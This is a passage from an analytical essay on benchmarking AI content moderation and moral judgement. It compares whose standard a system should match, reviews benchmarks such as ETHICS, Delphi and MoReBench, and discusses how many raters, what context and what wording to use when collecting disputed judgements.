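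Hiding nearly all the slow answers reduced accuracy surprisingly little, which is encouraging for using quick judgements instead. But Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor test of this, because the quick and slow answers were too similar and differences between people were hard to tell from noise. When all the slow answers were available, the algorithm with the lowest error ignored both the wording of the question and who was answering. It relied on other people's answers to the same question, so it couldn't have predicted answers about a new post that nobody had judged yet. Today's language models would make much better use of the wording.

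We can also learn little about moral judgement from the experiment, because "slow" meant eight minutes at most and every question had a factual answer. More thought might not bring people closer to agreement on a moral question. Drawing on the philosopher David Hume, Gabriel (2020) makes the related point in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that a person can be fully informed and perfectly logical and still want to harm others. For example, someone could spend five hours reading about youth crime, learn more of the statistics, and still feel the same contempt for teenagers.

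### Each user's own standard

If people can't agree on a standard, a platform could give each person their own. Christiano expected that virtual moderation would eventually show every user a personal version of the discussion. Kumar and colleagues tested a simple form of this using scores from the Perspective API. They looked for the score above which a filter should hide a comment, first for all participants together and then for each one separately. The shared cut-off matched what participants wanted to see in 37% of cases, and the personal cut-offs did so in 68%.

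The improvement is smaller than it sounds. Participants wanted to avoid only 35% of the comments that the shared filter would have hidden. Given that filter's accuracy of 37%, this implies that a filter that hid nothing would have been right roughly 60% of the time. The researchers also seem to have chosen each person's cut-off using the same ratings they then used to score it, which would inflate the result. The comparison with groups is more informative. Separate cut-offs for age groups raised accuracy by about a fifth, while separate cut-offs by race, politics or LGBTQ+ status didn't raise it.

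Personal standards are the only target that can give two people who disagree what they each want, though only for what each of them sees. A teenager can hide the hoodie comment from himself, but his teachers and neighbours will still read it. Kumar's participants seem to have cared about what other people see too. When they didn't want to see a comment, 70% of the time they also thought it shouldn't be allowed online. Gabriel is wary of preferences about other people's conduct, because acting on them automatically can restrict those people's freedom. Personal standards may therefore work well for ranking and filtering, but someone still has to decide whether a post stays up.

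### One comment, seven verdicts

Suppose that a platform removes a comment if its average rating reaches 2 ("moderately toxic") on a scale from 0 to 4. Suppose also that raters under 25 would give the hoodie comment an average of 2.7 and everyone else would give it 1.7. These ratings and the circumstances in the table are invented.

| Whose judgement | Verdict | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
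| One moderator | Stays up, as he has tolerated similar grumbling | A different moderator |
| Written policy | Stays up, as the policy protects race and religion but not age | Adding age to the list |
| Average rater | Stays up (1.82) | Recruiting many more young raters |
| Targeted group | Comes down (2.70) | Deciding that the comment targets someone else |
| Jury with three of twelve seats for under-25s | Stays up (1.95) | Giving under-25s a fourth seat |
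| People who have done their research | Comes down, as the poster's history shows that he means Black teenagers | Finding that he was mocking someone else's remark |
| Each user | Hidden from some, visible to others | A change in a user's own cut-off |

The average rater, the targeted group and the jury look like rival ideas, but here they are the same sum. If under-25s have a share *w* of the total weight, then

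average rating = 2.7*w* + 1.7(1 − *w*) = 1.7 + *w*

and the comment comes down once *w* reaches 30%. Under-25s made up 12% of Kumar and colleagues' participants. A targeted-group system gives them all the weight, and a jury gives them whatever the operator likes. The real gap between age groups is probably smaller than a full point, which would make the outcome less sensitive to the weights. None of these options gives any weight to actual kids, because every participant was an adult.

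The cut-off for calling a comment toxic can matter as much as whose judgement is used. Kumar and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic". Gordon and colleagues used the same data but lowered the cut-off to "slightly toxic". At that level, the average rater, the targeted group and the jury would all remove the comment.

### Fair principles for people who disagree

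Gabriel argues that designers should look for a fair way to choose principles for people who will go on disagreeing about morality, rather than try to discover the true moral theory and build it into machines. Philosophers disagree about whether objective moral facts exist, but he thinks designers don't need to settle the matter, because in practice an AI system can only follow some set of beliefs about what is good. People hold many different beliefs of this kind, and many of them are reasonable. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) builds on this argument and suggests that the principles should come from fair public deliberation and have people's active endorsement. They might differ according to local customs and the activity in question.

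On this view, a platform that removes the hoodie comment has to show its author that it chose the rule fairly, but it doesn't have to prove that he is wrong about morality. Bridging, which favours content that people on opposing sides both approve of, is one attempt to apply this idea to ranking.

A mother who thinks such comments put her son in danger may not care how fairly the platform chose its rule, and fair procedures can produce bad rules. Gabriel would presumably answer that procedure isn't the only constraint, since he also says AI should not act against people's basic interests. But people disagree about how much harm a comment like this does, so the platform still needs a way to settle the question.

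The argument becomes harder to apply when one asks who should decide the jury's makeup. In the experiment by Gordon and colleagues, each moderator decided it alone. Thirteen of the 16 said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments attacked. These are sensible aims, but all 18 people in the study were under 35 and nearly all of them moderated on Discord. Older people or moderators on other platforms might have chosen quite different juries. The users who would be subject to the juries' decisions had no say.

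The researchers suggest that platforms publish the make-up of their juries and let anyone test how a different jury would have decided. They compare this to American courts, where one side can object if the other removes a juror for an improper reason. A published policy allows the same kind of scrutiny, since people can argue about its wording, while one moderator's taste is much harder to argue with. Using the average rater also involves choices. Nobody chooses the raters one by one, but somebody chose the crowd-work site and the pay, and limited the survey to adults in the United States.

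Inviting more people to help choose still leaves open the question of whom to invite. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* mentions projects that draw up principles with representative samples of society or with the communities that a technology affects most. Choosing between those two is much like choosing between the average rater and the targeted group. The choice may be easier at this level, though, because people who will never agree about the hoodie comment might agree on how many seats young people should have, especially if they decide before they know which posts will come up. The platform would probably still organise the discussion and write the agenda.

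A system that follows a written policy matches the judgement of whoever wrote it, so a model that applied a censor's policy without error would get a perfect score on a benchmark built from that policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues say that CoPE's training does not depend on whether a policy is wise. They also cite a finding by Freedom House, which monitors political rights, that laws in at least 21 countries require or encourage platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured political, social or religious speech. They recommend licences that forbid uses such as mass surveillance, but recognise that such licences are hard to enforce.

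## Testing verdicts or testing reasons

After choosing whose judgement a system should match, a benchmark designer has to decide whether to score the verdict, the reason for it or both. Someone who wants the bike-lane post taken down has reached a verdict and probably has a reason. He might think that the word "parasite" dehumanises people, or that abuse like this scares residents away from local politics. Verdicts are much easier to score, and nearly all tests of moral judgement use them.

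### Verdicts that almost everyone shares

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples about everyday life. Its five parts follow different traditions in moral philosophy. A model has to judge whether a narrator did something clearly wrong, whether an excuse for not doing something is reasonable, whether a claim about fair treatment is reasonable, which character trait a person shows, and which of two situations is more pleasant. For example, if someone asks you to walk their dog, "the dog is sick" is a reasonable excuse, but "the neighbours don't walk theirs" is not.

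The researchers tried to exclude cases on which people disagree. They avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. For most of the yes-or-no questions, five crowd workers relabelled each example, and the team kept it only if at least four agreed. Longer stories came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The team kept stories that had at least 100 votes, with 95% of the votes on one side.

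This made the labels fairly robust. They came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, but raters in India agreed with 93.9% of them on the part about clear wrongdoing. However, a benchmark of posts that used the same filter would keep the obvious threats and discard the hoodie comment, along with most of the posts that make moderation difficult.

In 2020 the best model averaged 71% on the ordinary test questions and 48% on a harder set, against 24% for random guessing. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, picked 500 ETHICS items that seemed to depend on moral considerations and had people label them again. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority label on 88% to 89% of them. The items and scoring differ from those of 2020, so the results aren't exactly comparable. Two of the human raters agreed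 with each other only 88% of the time, which suggests that verdicts like these are of little use for telling good models apart.

ETHICS tests a model's existing knowledge, whereas Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained a model, Delphi, to predict the moral judgements of US participants (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, journal version 2025). Delphi handles small changes of context quite well. It labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

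On examples it had not seen, Delphi matched the crowd workers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, a model from 2023. The researchers conclude that AI systems need explicit moral teaching, but Delphi had also been trained far more on these particular raters' answers and their way of answering. GPT-3, an older model, rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when the researchers put some worked examples in its prompt, though the examples presumably didn't make it more moral.

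Delphi also picked up its raters' prejudices. The team wrote about 8,000 statements that gave a right from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a particular group, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them overall and with 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Delphi may therefore have learned both that some groups lack these rights in practice and that people think they should have them.

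### The argument that ethics cannot have a benchmark

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark for whether a system is ethical. They begin with moral dilemmas, which AI researchers have often used as test questions. In one pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. You can save them in the first version by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the second by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, would act in both cases. Followers of Kant would at least refuse to push the man, because that uses him as a mere means. Most people say they would divert the trolley but wouldn't push the man.

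Philosophers use the pair to find out which features of a case drive people's intuitions. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that such a dilemma has no right answer by design, so anyone who marks a machine's answer right or wrong misunderstands what the dilemma is for.

A researcher might instead use the public's answers as the reference, as tests based on the Moral Machine survey do. But those answers only describe what people say they would do, and it doesn't follow that a machine should do the same.

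The argument then turns to benchmarks in general, which need a ground truth, a set of correct answers to compare a model's answers with. A benchmark for ethics therefore presupposes that moral facts exist and that we can know them. Philosophers who work on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are, haven't settled this. Some think "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false. Others think all such claims are false because nothing in the world makes them true.

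Finally, LaCroix and Luccioni argue that the project would fail even if the moral truth were known, because no dataset covers the endless supply of rare situations in the world. A system making moral decisions may hurt someone when it meets an unfamiliar situation, whereas a chess program risks only losing a game.

These steps are not equally convincing. The point about dilemmas counts against trolley problems but not against ETHICS, whose designers deliberately left dilemmas out. The point about rare situations would also rule out benchmarks for medical diagnosis, where most people would see it as a reason to distrust a high score, not to stop testing. The argument about ground truth is more serious, but LaCroix and Luccioni claim only that designers have assumed moral facts exist without arguing for it. They don't deny that such facts exist, and their argument doesn't show that a benchmark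 is impossible.

### Agreement with a named population

A designer can avoid the assumption by claiming less. Suppose she claims only that her benchmark measures agreement with the adult residents of one town in 2026. A survey can discover whether most of them would take down the bike-lane post, whatever the truth about metaethics. Jiang and colleagues take roughly this position, since they released Delphi's training data without endorsing the judgements in it. LaCroix and Luccioni might accept much of it too. They recommend talking about "values" instead of "ethics" because researchers then have to say whose values they mean.

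But the designer can then say only that a system scoring 95% agrees with the residents more than one scoring 85%, not that it is more ethical. She also can't say that the residents are wrong. If they all believed that homeless people have no right to own property, a system that agreed with them would get full marks. Jiang and colleagues could call Delphi's answers about rights biased only because they brought in a second standard, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and assumed that it applied to everyone regardless of what the crowd workers thought.

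The comparison with Go is also flawed. AlphaGo could win with moves that no human would have played, but a system that notices something morally important that every rater missed will lose a point for it.

A platform can probably accept these losses, because it usually needs to know how its users would judge a post or how its policy applies to it, and seldom the moral truth. It could also follow the Delphi team's example and keep a short list of protections that no majority of raters can override.

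Snoswell and colleagues would stop judging models against a single correct answer. They surveyed 69 evaluations of language models' moral competence from 2020 to 2025 and found that 75% compared the models' verdicts with some reference answer. Only 15% checked whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning within the range that sensible people could accept. Snoswell and colleagues want systems that reach verdicts within that range, give adequate reasons for them, treat similar cases alike and make understandable mistakes. For the bike-lane post, either leaving it up or showing it to fewer people might be acceptable, but banning the author for life would not. A system should also treat the same insult the same way when it is aimed at people who voted against the lane.

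Someone still has to decide where the acceptable range ends, and people will disagree about that too. They may disagree less, though, since it is easier to agree that a lifetime ban is excessive than to agree on the best response.

### Marking the reasoning

Whether a verdict is reasonable depends partly on the reasons for it, and the surveyed evaluations provided much less evidence about those. Nearly half asked models to justify their verdicts, and 39% assessed the quality of the reasoning. None checked whether the stated justification had produced the verdict.

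*MoReBench* (2025) scores moral reasoning using 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria for judging responses to them. In one scenario, students at a chess club rely so heavily on an AI tutor that they are no longer learning to think for themselves, but cutting back its help could hurt them in an important tournament. The benchmark scores responses to this scenario against a rubric rather than a correct verdict. One of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote the rubric, which lists at least 20 things a good response should include or avoid, and a second expert reviewed it.

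Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental) and belongs to one of five categories: identifying what matters, reasoning clearly, weighing considerations against each other, giving helpful advice and avoiding harmful advice. An AI judge decides which criteria are met by the reasoning that the tested model wrote before its final answer. When checked against human experts, the judge had an F1 score of at least 0.76, which is decent but still means many mistakes.

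The researchers tested 14 models from 2025, which on average satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in a company blog post also called *MoReBench*, use the chess club example to show the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected that the tutor was hindering learning, but its answer didn't address the conflict. GPT-5 mini weighed the benefit of independent thinking against the value of the tutor's help and proposed a compromise.

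The gap between 81% and 48% probably exaggerates the weakness. Some of the credit for harmlessness is easy to earn, because even an empty answer would avoid everything that a rubric penalises. Models' scores also rose when Zhu and Lazar rewrote some of the criteria, which suggests that part of the apparent weakness came from the rubrics. The length of an answer also affects its score. In three of the five model families, the smallest model scored highest, perhaps because small models write out steps that larger ones skip.

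A good score could also overstate what a model understands, because the model may imitate moral reasoning without grasping it. *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) calls this the facsimile problem. Rubrics are quite vulnerable to it, because a model trained on a lot of philosophy can mention the expected considerations in a dilemma without any of them affecting its answer.

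### How a rubric can carry contested values

The author of a rubric decides what deserves a mention and how much each mention is worth, so even a rubric without a verdict isn't fully neutral. For example, two philosophers could write the same four criteria for the bike-lane post but weight them differently.

| Criterion | Philosopher A | Philosopher B |
|---|---|---|
| Says that people must be free to attack political decisions | +3 | +1 |
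| Considers whether abuse drives people out of public life | +1 | +3 |
| Recommends a specific action | +2 | +2 |
| Suggests publishing the author's address | −3 | −3 |

One system's response discusses political freedom and another's discusses abuse. Both recommend an action, and neither suggests that anyone publish an address. If the score is the weight of the criteria that a response handles correctly, divided by the total weight of 9, the first system gets 8/9 from philosopher A and 6/9 from philosopher B, while the second gets 6/9 from A and 8/9 from B. Each philosopher's criteria therefore favour a different system, although neither philosopher has said what should happen to the post.

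*MoReBench* includes a test for this kind of bias. For 30 cases, experts wrote two sets of good essays defending opposite conclusions, and the sets had almost the same average score, 0.53 and 0.55. But the researchers had assigned the first set's conclusions at random, so a rubric that favoured one side in every case would help each set about half the time, and the averages would still be roughly equal. The result shows only that neither set had an overall advantage.

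Some values are built into the categories. The harmful advice category, for instance, includes illegal advice, so a rubric could penalise a response that helped a dissident get round a censorship law. The experts' backgrounds matter too. More than half were American, and Handoko and colleagues acknowledge that most came from Western countries.

The researchers also asked models to reason within one named moral theory at a time, and experts wrote separate rubrics for each theory. Models averaged 66% on Kant's ethics but 57% on a theory that derives morality from bargains between self-interested people. A platform scoring moral reasoning would therefore have to specify which kind.

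### Finding what matters in a messy thread

In almost all these tests, the scenarios come with the morally important facts already picked out. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and then testing it on the last 1%. A moderator has to find those facts first, for example by spotting a threat in the middle of an argument about parking.

In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) gave models a task closer to a moderator's job. They asked the models to identify which of five kinds of moral concern, such as care or fairness, appeared in real tweets, Reddit comments and news articles. They estimated the right answers from about 250,000 human labels, giving more weight to reliable raters. On average, human raters missed 53% of the concerns and the models missed 19%, but the models raised more false alarms (16% against 10%).

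These figures favour the models slightly, because the researchers counted each model as one more rater when estimating the right answers. It is also hard to distinguish sensitivity to moral language from over-reading. One comment asked, "Anyone think Macron should dispose of the Algerian dictator?" No rater marked any moral language in it, but Claude Sonnet 4 marked care, fairness and authority. An outside expert agreed with the models in most of the disputed cases the researchers selected.

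Models also seem fairly good at ignoring distractions. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, asked eight recent models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then asked again after adding irrelevant details, an unrelated story or an old chat. They compared the lists using software that measures how similar two texts are in meaning, rather than an AI judge, which would have needed the ability they were testing. Lists for the same case with and without the added material had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, while lists from unrelated cases averaged about 0.61.

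This result is more encouraging than those in *Discerning What Matters* (2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping team that also hid moral features among irrelevant details. But it shows only that the models' answers are stable, and a model that overlooks the threat in both versions of a case would also give stable answers.

### The same verdict on different grounds

Machidon and colleagues compared verdicts and reasons directly. Their 500 items included 100 from each part of ETHICS. Three raters from a pool of five judged each item. The three large commercial models and four smaller open ones judged the same items under the same instructions.

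On three of the five parts, the raters and models chose their reasons from fixed lists. For an act that they judged wrong, they could pick one or more of ten principles: harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping, justice, making amends, doing good, gratitude, self-improvement, freedom and respect. For an excuse, they said whether it was reasonable, then classified the case as one where the duty was impossible to fulfil, the excuse was irrelevant, or the matter was morally right or morally wrong. They could also add principles from the same list. For a claim about fairness, they chose between deserved, undeserved, partial, impartial and "other". On the remaining two parts, they explained their judgements in their own words, and the researchers haven't yet analysed those explanations.

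The table shows how closely their reasons matched. Where people could pick several principles, the figure is the number of principles both people in a pair picked, divided by the number at least one of them picked. If one chose harm and respect and the other chose harm and promise-keeping, the figure is 1/3. In the other cases, it is the share of pairs that chose the same reason.

| Reasons compared | Two raters | Two large commercial models | A rater and a model |
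|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, for everyday acts | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Main reason, for excuses | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Principles, for excuses | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Main reason, for claims about fairness | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The commercial models gave reasons similar to each other's and less similar to the raters'. But the raters' reasons also differed from one another, and a model's reasons overlapped with a rater's only slightly less than a second rater's did. The last column also includes the four weaker models. On these figures alone, the title *Agreement Is Not Alignment* sounds too strong.

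The reasons each side preferred are better evidence. For excuses, the raters most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the commercial models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. In one item, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth gives the excuse that he stole the car. All the raters and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three raters called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong, apparently because of the theft. For everyday acts, the commercial models cited respect more often than the raters did (26% of the principles they named, against 18%) and cited promises and truthfulness less often.

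Machidon and colleagues don't give a single figure for how often a model reached the raters' verdict for different reasons. The percentages above cover all the reasons given, so some of the gap may come from items where the verdicts also differed. The five raters also shared a broadly Central European background, and another group might have used "morally wrong" more often. Still, a benchmark that tested only verdicts would have given Claude and Gemini almost the same score, at 88.9% and 88.7% agreement with the raters, although Gemini's reasons were considerably further from the raters' than Claude's were.

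### What a user can do with a reason

A user whose post is removed will want to know why. Snoswell and colleagues argue that people who disagree show each other respect by justifying themselves, and that reasons also make a decision-maker predictable. Giving the user a wrong reason can be worse than giving none, because the user may act on it.

Suppose a resident posts, "Parasite. Vote for this lane again and I'll be waiting outside your house." Human reviewers remove it as a threat. An AI system reaches the same verdict but tells the author that the post was disrespectful. The author then deletes the word "parasite" and posts the threat again, believing that he has fixed the problem. If the system did remove the post for disrespect, it may allow the new version, and it will probably remove the original bike-lane insult, which the reviewers would leave up.

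A designer can test whether a system removes a post for its threat or its insult by using three versions of the post, one with both, one with only the threat and one with only the insult. A system that removes posts for threats but not for insults will remove the first two and keep the third. This test scores only verdicts, but it gives better evidence of the system's reasons than an explanation would, since a language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any decision.

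The reason given in the notice to the user needs to be checked separately from the decision to remove the post. This should be easier than marking an essay, because a written policy lists the permitted grounds for removal. Raters can record which rule a post breaks, and a script can compare that with the rule in the notice. Reasons for ranking are harder to check. A resident may reasonably ask why her neighbours saw an insult above the library's opening hours, but no rule put it there. "People were likely to reply" is an accurate explanation, but few would accept it as a justification.

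## Collecting judgements from people who disagree

Suppose five raters judge the bike-lane post, and three say "remove" while two say "keep". One of the two may have clicked without reading, and the other may think that people in politics should put up with insults. If the dataset stores only the count, its users can't tell these two votes apart. The dataset's designer would want to discard the careless click but keep the difference of opinion. How much of each she collects depends on the posts, context, wording and raters she chooses.

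### Which posts to include

The easiest way to get consistent labels is to leave out contested items. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) does this with ContentBench, which tests whether cheap language models can sort short posts about academic research into five categories, such as sincere praise and sarcastic criticism. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts. Those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 then labelled them independently, and a post entered the dataset only if all three chose the same label. Haman checked the final 1,000 labels himself.

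The best low-cost model, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched 99.8% of the labels. Half of the test consists of sarcastic posts that the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had misread, and one small model recognised only 4% of those, so the test isn't trivial. But it contains no posts on which the three leading models disagreed, so the 99.8% doesn't measure how Gemini would handle such posts. Haman says the results apply only to clear cases.

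The unanimity rule probably isn't the main reason for the high score. The three models disagreed on only 18 of the 518 candidates for the other half of the test, presumably because a model had written each post to fit a category. Also, the task was to recognise a post's tone, which is easier to agree on than whether the post should stay up.

The same rule would remove much more from a benchmark of moral judgements. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), 40 people judged the safety of each of 990 chatbot conversations. The raters split almost evenly on about a quarter of them, with 15 to 25 votes on each side. A small human jury wouldn't reliably detect these splits either, because when opinion is evenly divided, three random raters will be unanimous a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³).

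Dropping contested posts can also hide differences between systems. Suppose a benchmark has 700 easy posts and 300 contested ones. Two systems both match the majority label on 98% of the easy posts, but one matches it on 80% of the contested posts and the other on 55%. Their overall scores are 92.6% and 85.1%, but both would score 98% if the benchmark left out the contested posts.

A model used to find more hard cases may be wrong about which posts are hard. *PerspectiveMod* (Vecchi, Falk and colleagues, 2025) used models to predict which comments in online debates needed a moderator, then selected twice as many comments predicted to need one as not. The predictions had almost no correlation with the judgements of experienced moderators (between −0.08 and 0.08). So it is sensible to include some randomly chosen posts too, which also show how well a system would do on typical content.

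### How much context to show

A councillor who quotes the bike-lane insult to condemn it uses the same words as its author. Raters who see only those words have to guess the context, and they may guess differently. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* cites work by Yu and colleagues in which people changed their judgement of most comments after seeing more context.

Context takes raters time to read. Vecchi and colleagues showed raters the topic and the preceding comment when these were available, and together they were nearly as long as the comment being rated. A designer can test whether context is worth the extra reading time by showing the thread to half the raters in a pilot. If those raters agree with each other much more than the other half do, missing context was causing some of the disagreement.

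However, raters shouldn't see a model's opinion. Haman cites an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues in which suggestions from a language model shifted people's labels on subjective tasks. The experts who worked on PerspectiveMod saw a chart of the qualities that had influenced the sampling model's prediction. The chart doesn't seem to have swayed them much, since their judgements bore little relation to the predictions.

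### How to word the question

Vecchi and colleagues asked raters whether a comment needed "moderation", by which they meant any useful intervention, including asking for clarification or inviting other views. A third of the raters wanted a moderator to step in on a polite suggestion for a city car-sharing scheme. Presumably few of them wanted it taken down, so a study of removal needs to ask about removal specifically.

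Instructions also need to settle foreseeable borderline cases, such as whether quoting an insult counts as making one. According to *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, people who commission labels often list the permitted answers without explaining how to interpret them. A short pilot in which raters give their reasons will expose many of these gaps.

### Why raters disagree

The table sets out four causes of disagreement, using the bike-lane post as the example.

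| Cause | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | A rater sees "brain-dead" and clicks "remove" | Add posts with obvious answers, record the time spent, and ask again later |
| Ambiguous instructions | One rater applies the policy and another reports offence | Ask for reasons, then reword the question and see whether the split narrows |
| Missing context | One rater imagines a joke between friends | Show the thread to half the raters |
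| Different values | One rater thinks abuse is part of politics and another thinks it drives people out | Check that the split survives clearer instructions and more context, and that raters repeat their answers |

Some inattentive raters skim for swear words. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* quotes two comments that software misjudged because it relied on swear words: "She looks like a horse", which is abusive without swearing, and an apology in which the writer calls himself an asshole. Including a few posts of each kind would help to identify these raters. Very fast answers are another sign of inattention.

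Asking raters to judge the same posts twice separates carelessness from more stable causes of disagreement. Suppose every rater has a settled opinion of each post but gives the opposite answer 10% of the time by mistake. Each rater will then agree with herself on 82% of posts (0.9² + 0.1²), and any two raters with the same settled opinions will also agree on 82%. If they agree on only 65%, some of their settled opinions must differ. The test doesn't show why they differ, since a rater who has misunderstood the instructions may repeat her answers just as reliably as one with unusual values.

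Aroyo and colleagues repeated their whole exercise after four months, and 19 raters took part both times. Eleven of them contradicted themselves at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Raters judged about 400 conversations each per round, on average, and answered 25 questions about each conversation, so ten contradictions is not many, but 3,199 is far too many to be occasional slips. Some raters may also have changed their minds in four months. A gap of a week or two would measure carelessness better, although raters might then remember some of their answers.

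Designers can also use statistical methods, many derived from a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene, to estimate how reliable each rater is and give the reliable ones more weight. The original model assumes that every item has a correct answer, so it can assign high error rates to raters who consistently hold a minority opinion on a question of values.

### Experts and crowd workers

PerspectiveMod suggests that using experts is not a good way to reduce disagreement. Vecchi and colleagues spent nine months recruiting five people who had moderated or researched online discussions. These experts judged 225 comments from a civic participation site and from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. An average of 6.5 workers from the crowd-work site Prolific also judged each comment, after taking two short tutorials.

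The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The experts' kappa was 0.055. For example, if each expert had called for intervention on 30% of comments, two of them would have agreed on 58% of comments by chance, and a kappa of 0.055 would mean they agreed on about 60%. The crowd workers judged the comments in batches, and their kappa ranged from −0.095 to 0.221.

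The experts generally wanted to intervene on fewer than 30% of comments, while some crowd workers wanted to intervene on up to 90%. Crowd workers reacted most to misinformation, disrespect and inappropriate language. For experts, the best predictor of wanting to intervene was whether a comment was constructive. This comparison is a little unfair because the crowd workers scored each quality on a five-point scale and the experts filled in a different form. Five experts are also too few to represent a profession.

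Still, the results are a reason not to treat experts' labels as the correct answers to a question this broad. Experts may agree more when they apply a detailed policy they know well, and they are the natural choice when that policy is the target. To measure what users would accept, the designer needs ordinary users, and enough of them that one person who wants to intervene on everything has little influence.

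Recruiting a balanced crowd is hard. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* notes that some crowd workers hide their location to qualify for better-paid tasks. Balancing age and sex may also miss the differences that matter. In PerspectiveMod, no single fact about the crowd workers' backgrounds did much to explain their decisions. However, Aroyo and colleagues found differences by country and gender, so it is worth recording both, along with raters' experience of online discussion and what they think moderators are for.

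### How many people should judge each post

Suppose again that 60% of people would remove the bike-lane post. Five random raters will return a majority for "keep" if none, one or two of them say "remove". The chance of this is

0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ = 0.010 + 0.077 + 0.230 ≈ 0.32

Even careful, honest raters will produce the wrong majority this often. With 25 raters, the chance falls to about 15%. The table gives this chance for other levels of agreement.

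| Share who would remove the post | 5 raters | 25 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 41% | 31% | 16% |
| 60% | 32% | 15% | 2% |
| 75% | 10% | 0.3% | Almost 0 |
| 90% | 0.9% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

Five raters are plenty when 90% of people agree. When only 55% agree, even 101 raters will often get the majority view wrong, and it makes more sense to record the split than to keep paying more raters to identify the majority. But estimating the split also takes many raters. For the 60% post, the typical error in the estimated share is about 22 percentage points with five raters, 10 with 25 and 5 with 100.

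### Dividing a fixed budget between posts and raters

A designer collecting 1,000 judgements could get one for each of 1,000 posts or 20 for each of 50 posts. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) compare this choice to judging a restaurant by asking 1,000 people to try one meal each or asking 20 people to try the same 50 meals.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied the choice with a simulator in *Forest vs Tree*. They fitted it to real datasets so that it could generate any number of realistic human ratings. It also generated answers from two imaginary systems, one that answered just as the human pool did and one that did the same but with added errors. The first system was better by design, so a good benchmark should detect the difference. The researchers looked for the smallest budget at which the difference was statistically significant, meaning that two equally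 good systems would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time.

The datasets were Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings, DICES (350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety), D3code (4,554 items that people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness) and two sets of labels for tweets about jobs. The table gives the smallest sufficient budget for two ways of scoring a system: whether it matches the majority label, and how closely it matches the full spread of answers. The number in brackets is the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result.

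| Dataset | Matching the majority | Matching the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| DICES | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| D3code | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Jobs, 5 possible answers | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Jobs, 12 possible answers | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

Adding raters per post is better than adding posts if the spread of judgements matters, but adding posts is usually better if only the majority judgement matters. Pandita and colleagues conclude that a designer can account for disagreement with 1,000 judgements or fewer, but almost always needs more than ten raters per item to keep the total that low. The usual practice is to have one to five raters per item.

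These numbers don't translate directly into a study design. At 120 raters per post, 1,000 ratings cover only eight posts, and the last row of the table uses a single tweet. That can be enough to distinguish two hypothetical systems whose errors are random, but real systems tend to fail on particular kinds of post, such as sarcasm or veiled threats, and eight posts would miss most of these. The researchers also couldn't afford to collect new ratings to check their results.

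Other work supports both rating more items and collecting more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating each document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. It didn't test anything like ten or twenty ratings per document. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even five to ten numerical ratings per item were too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 judgements in total, to tell two systems apart by their average error.

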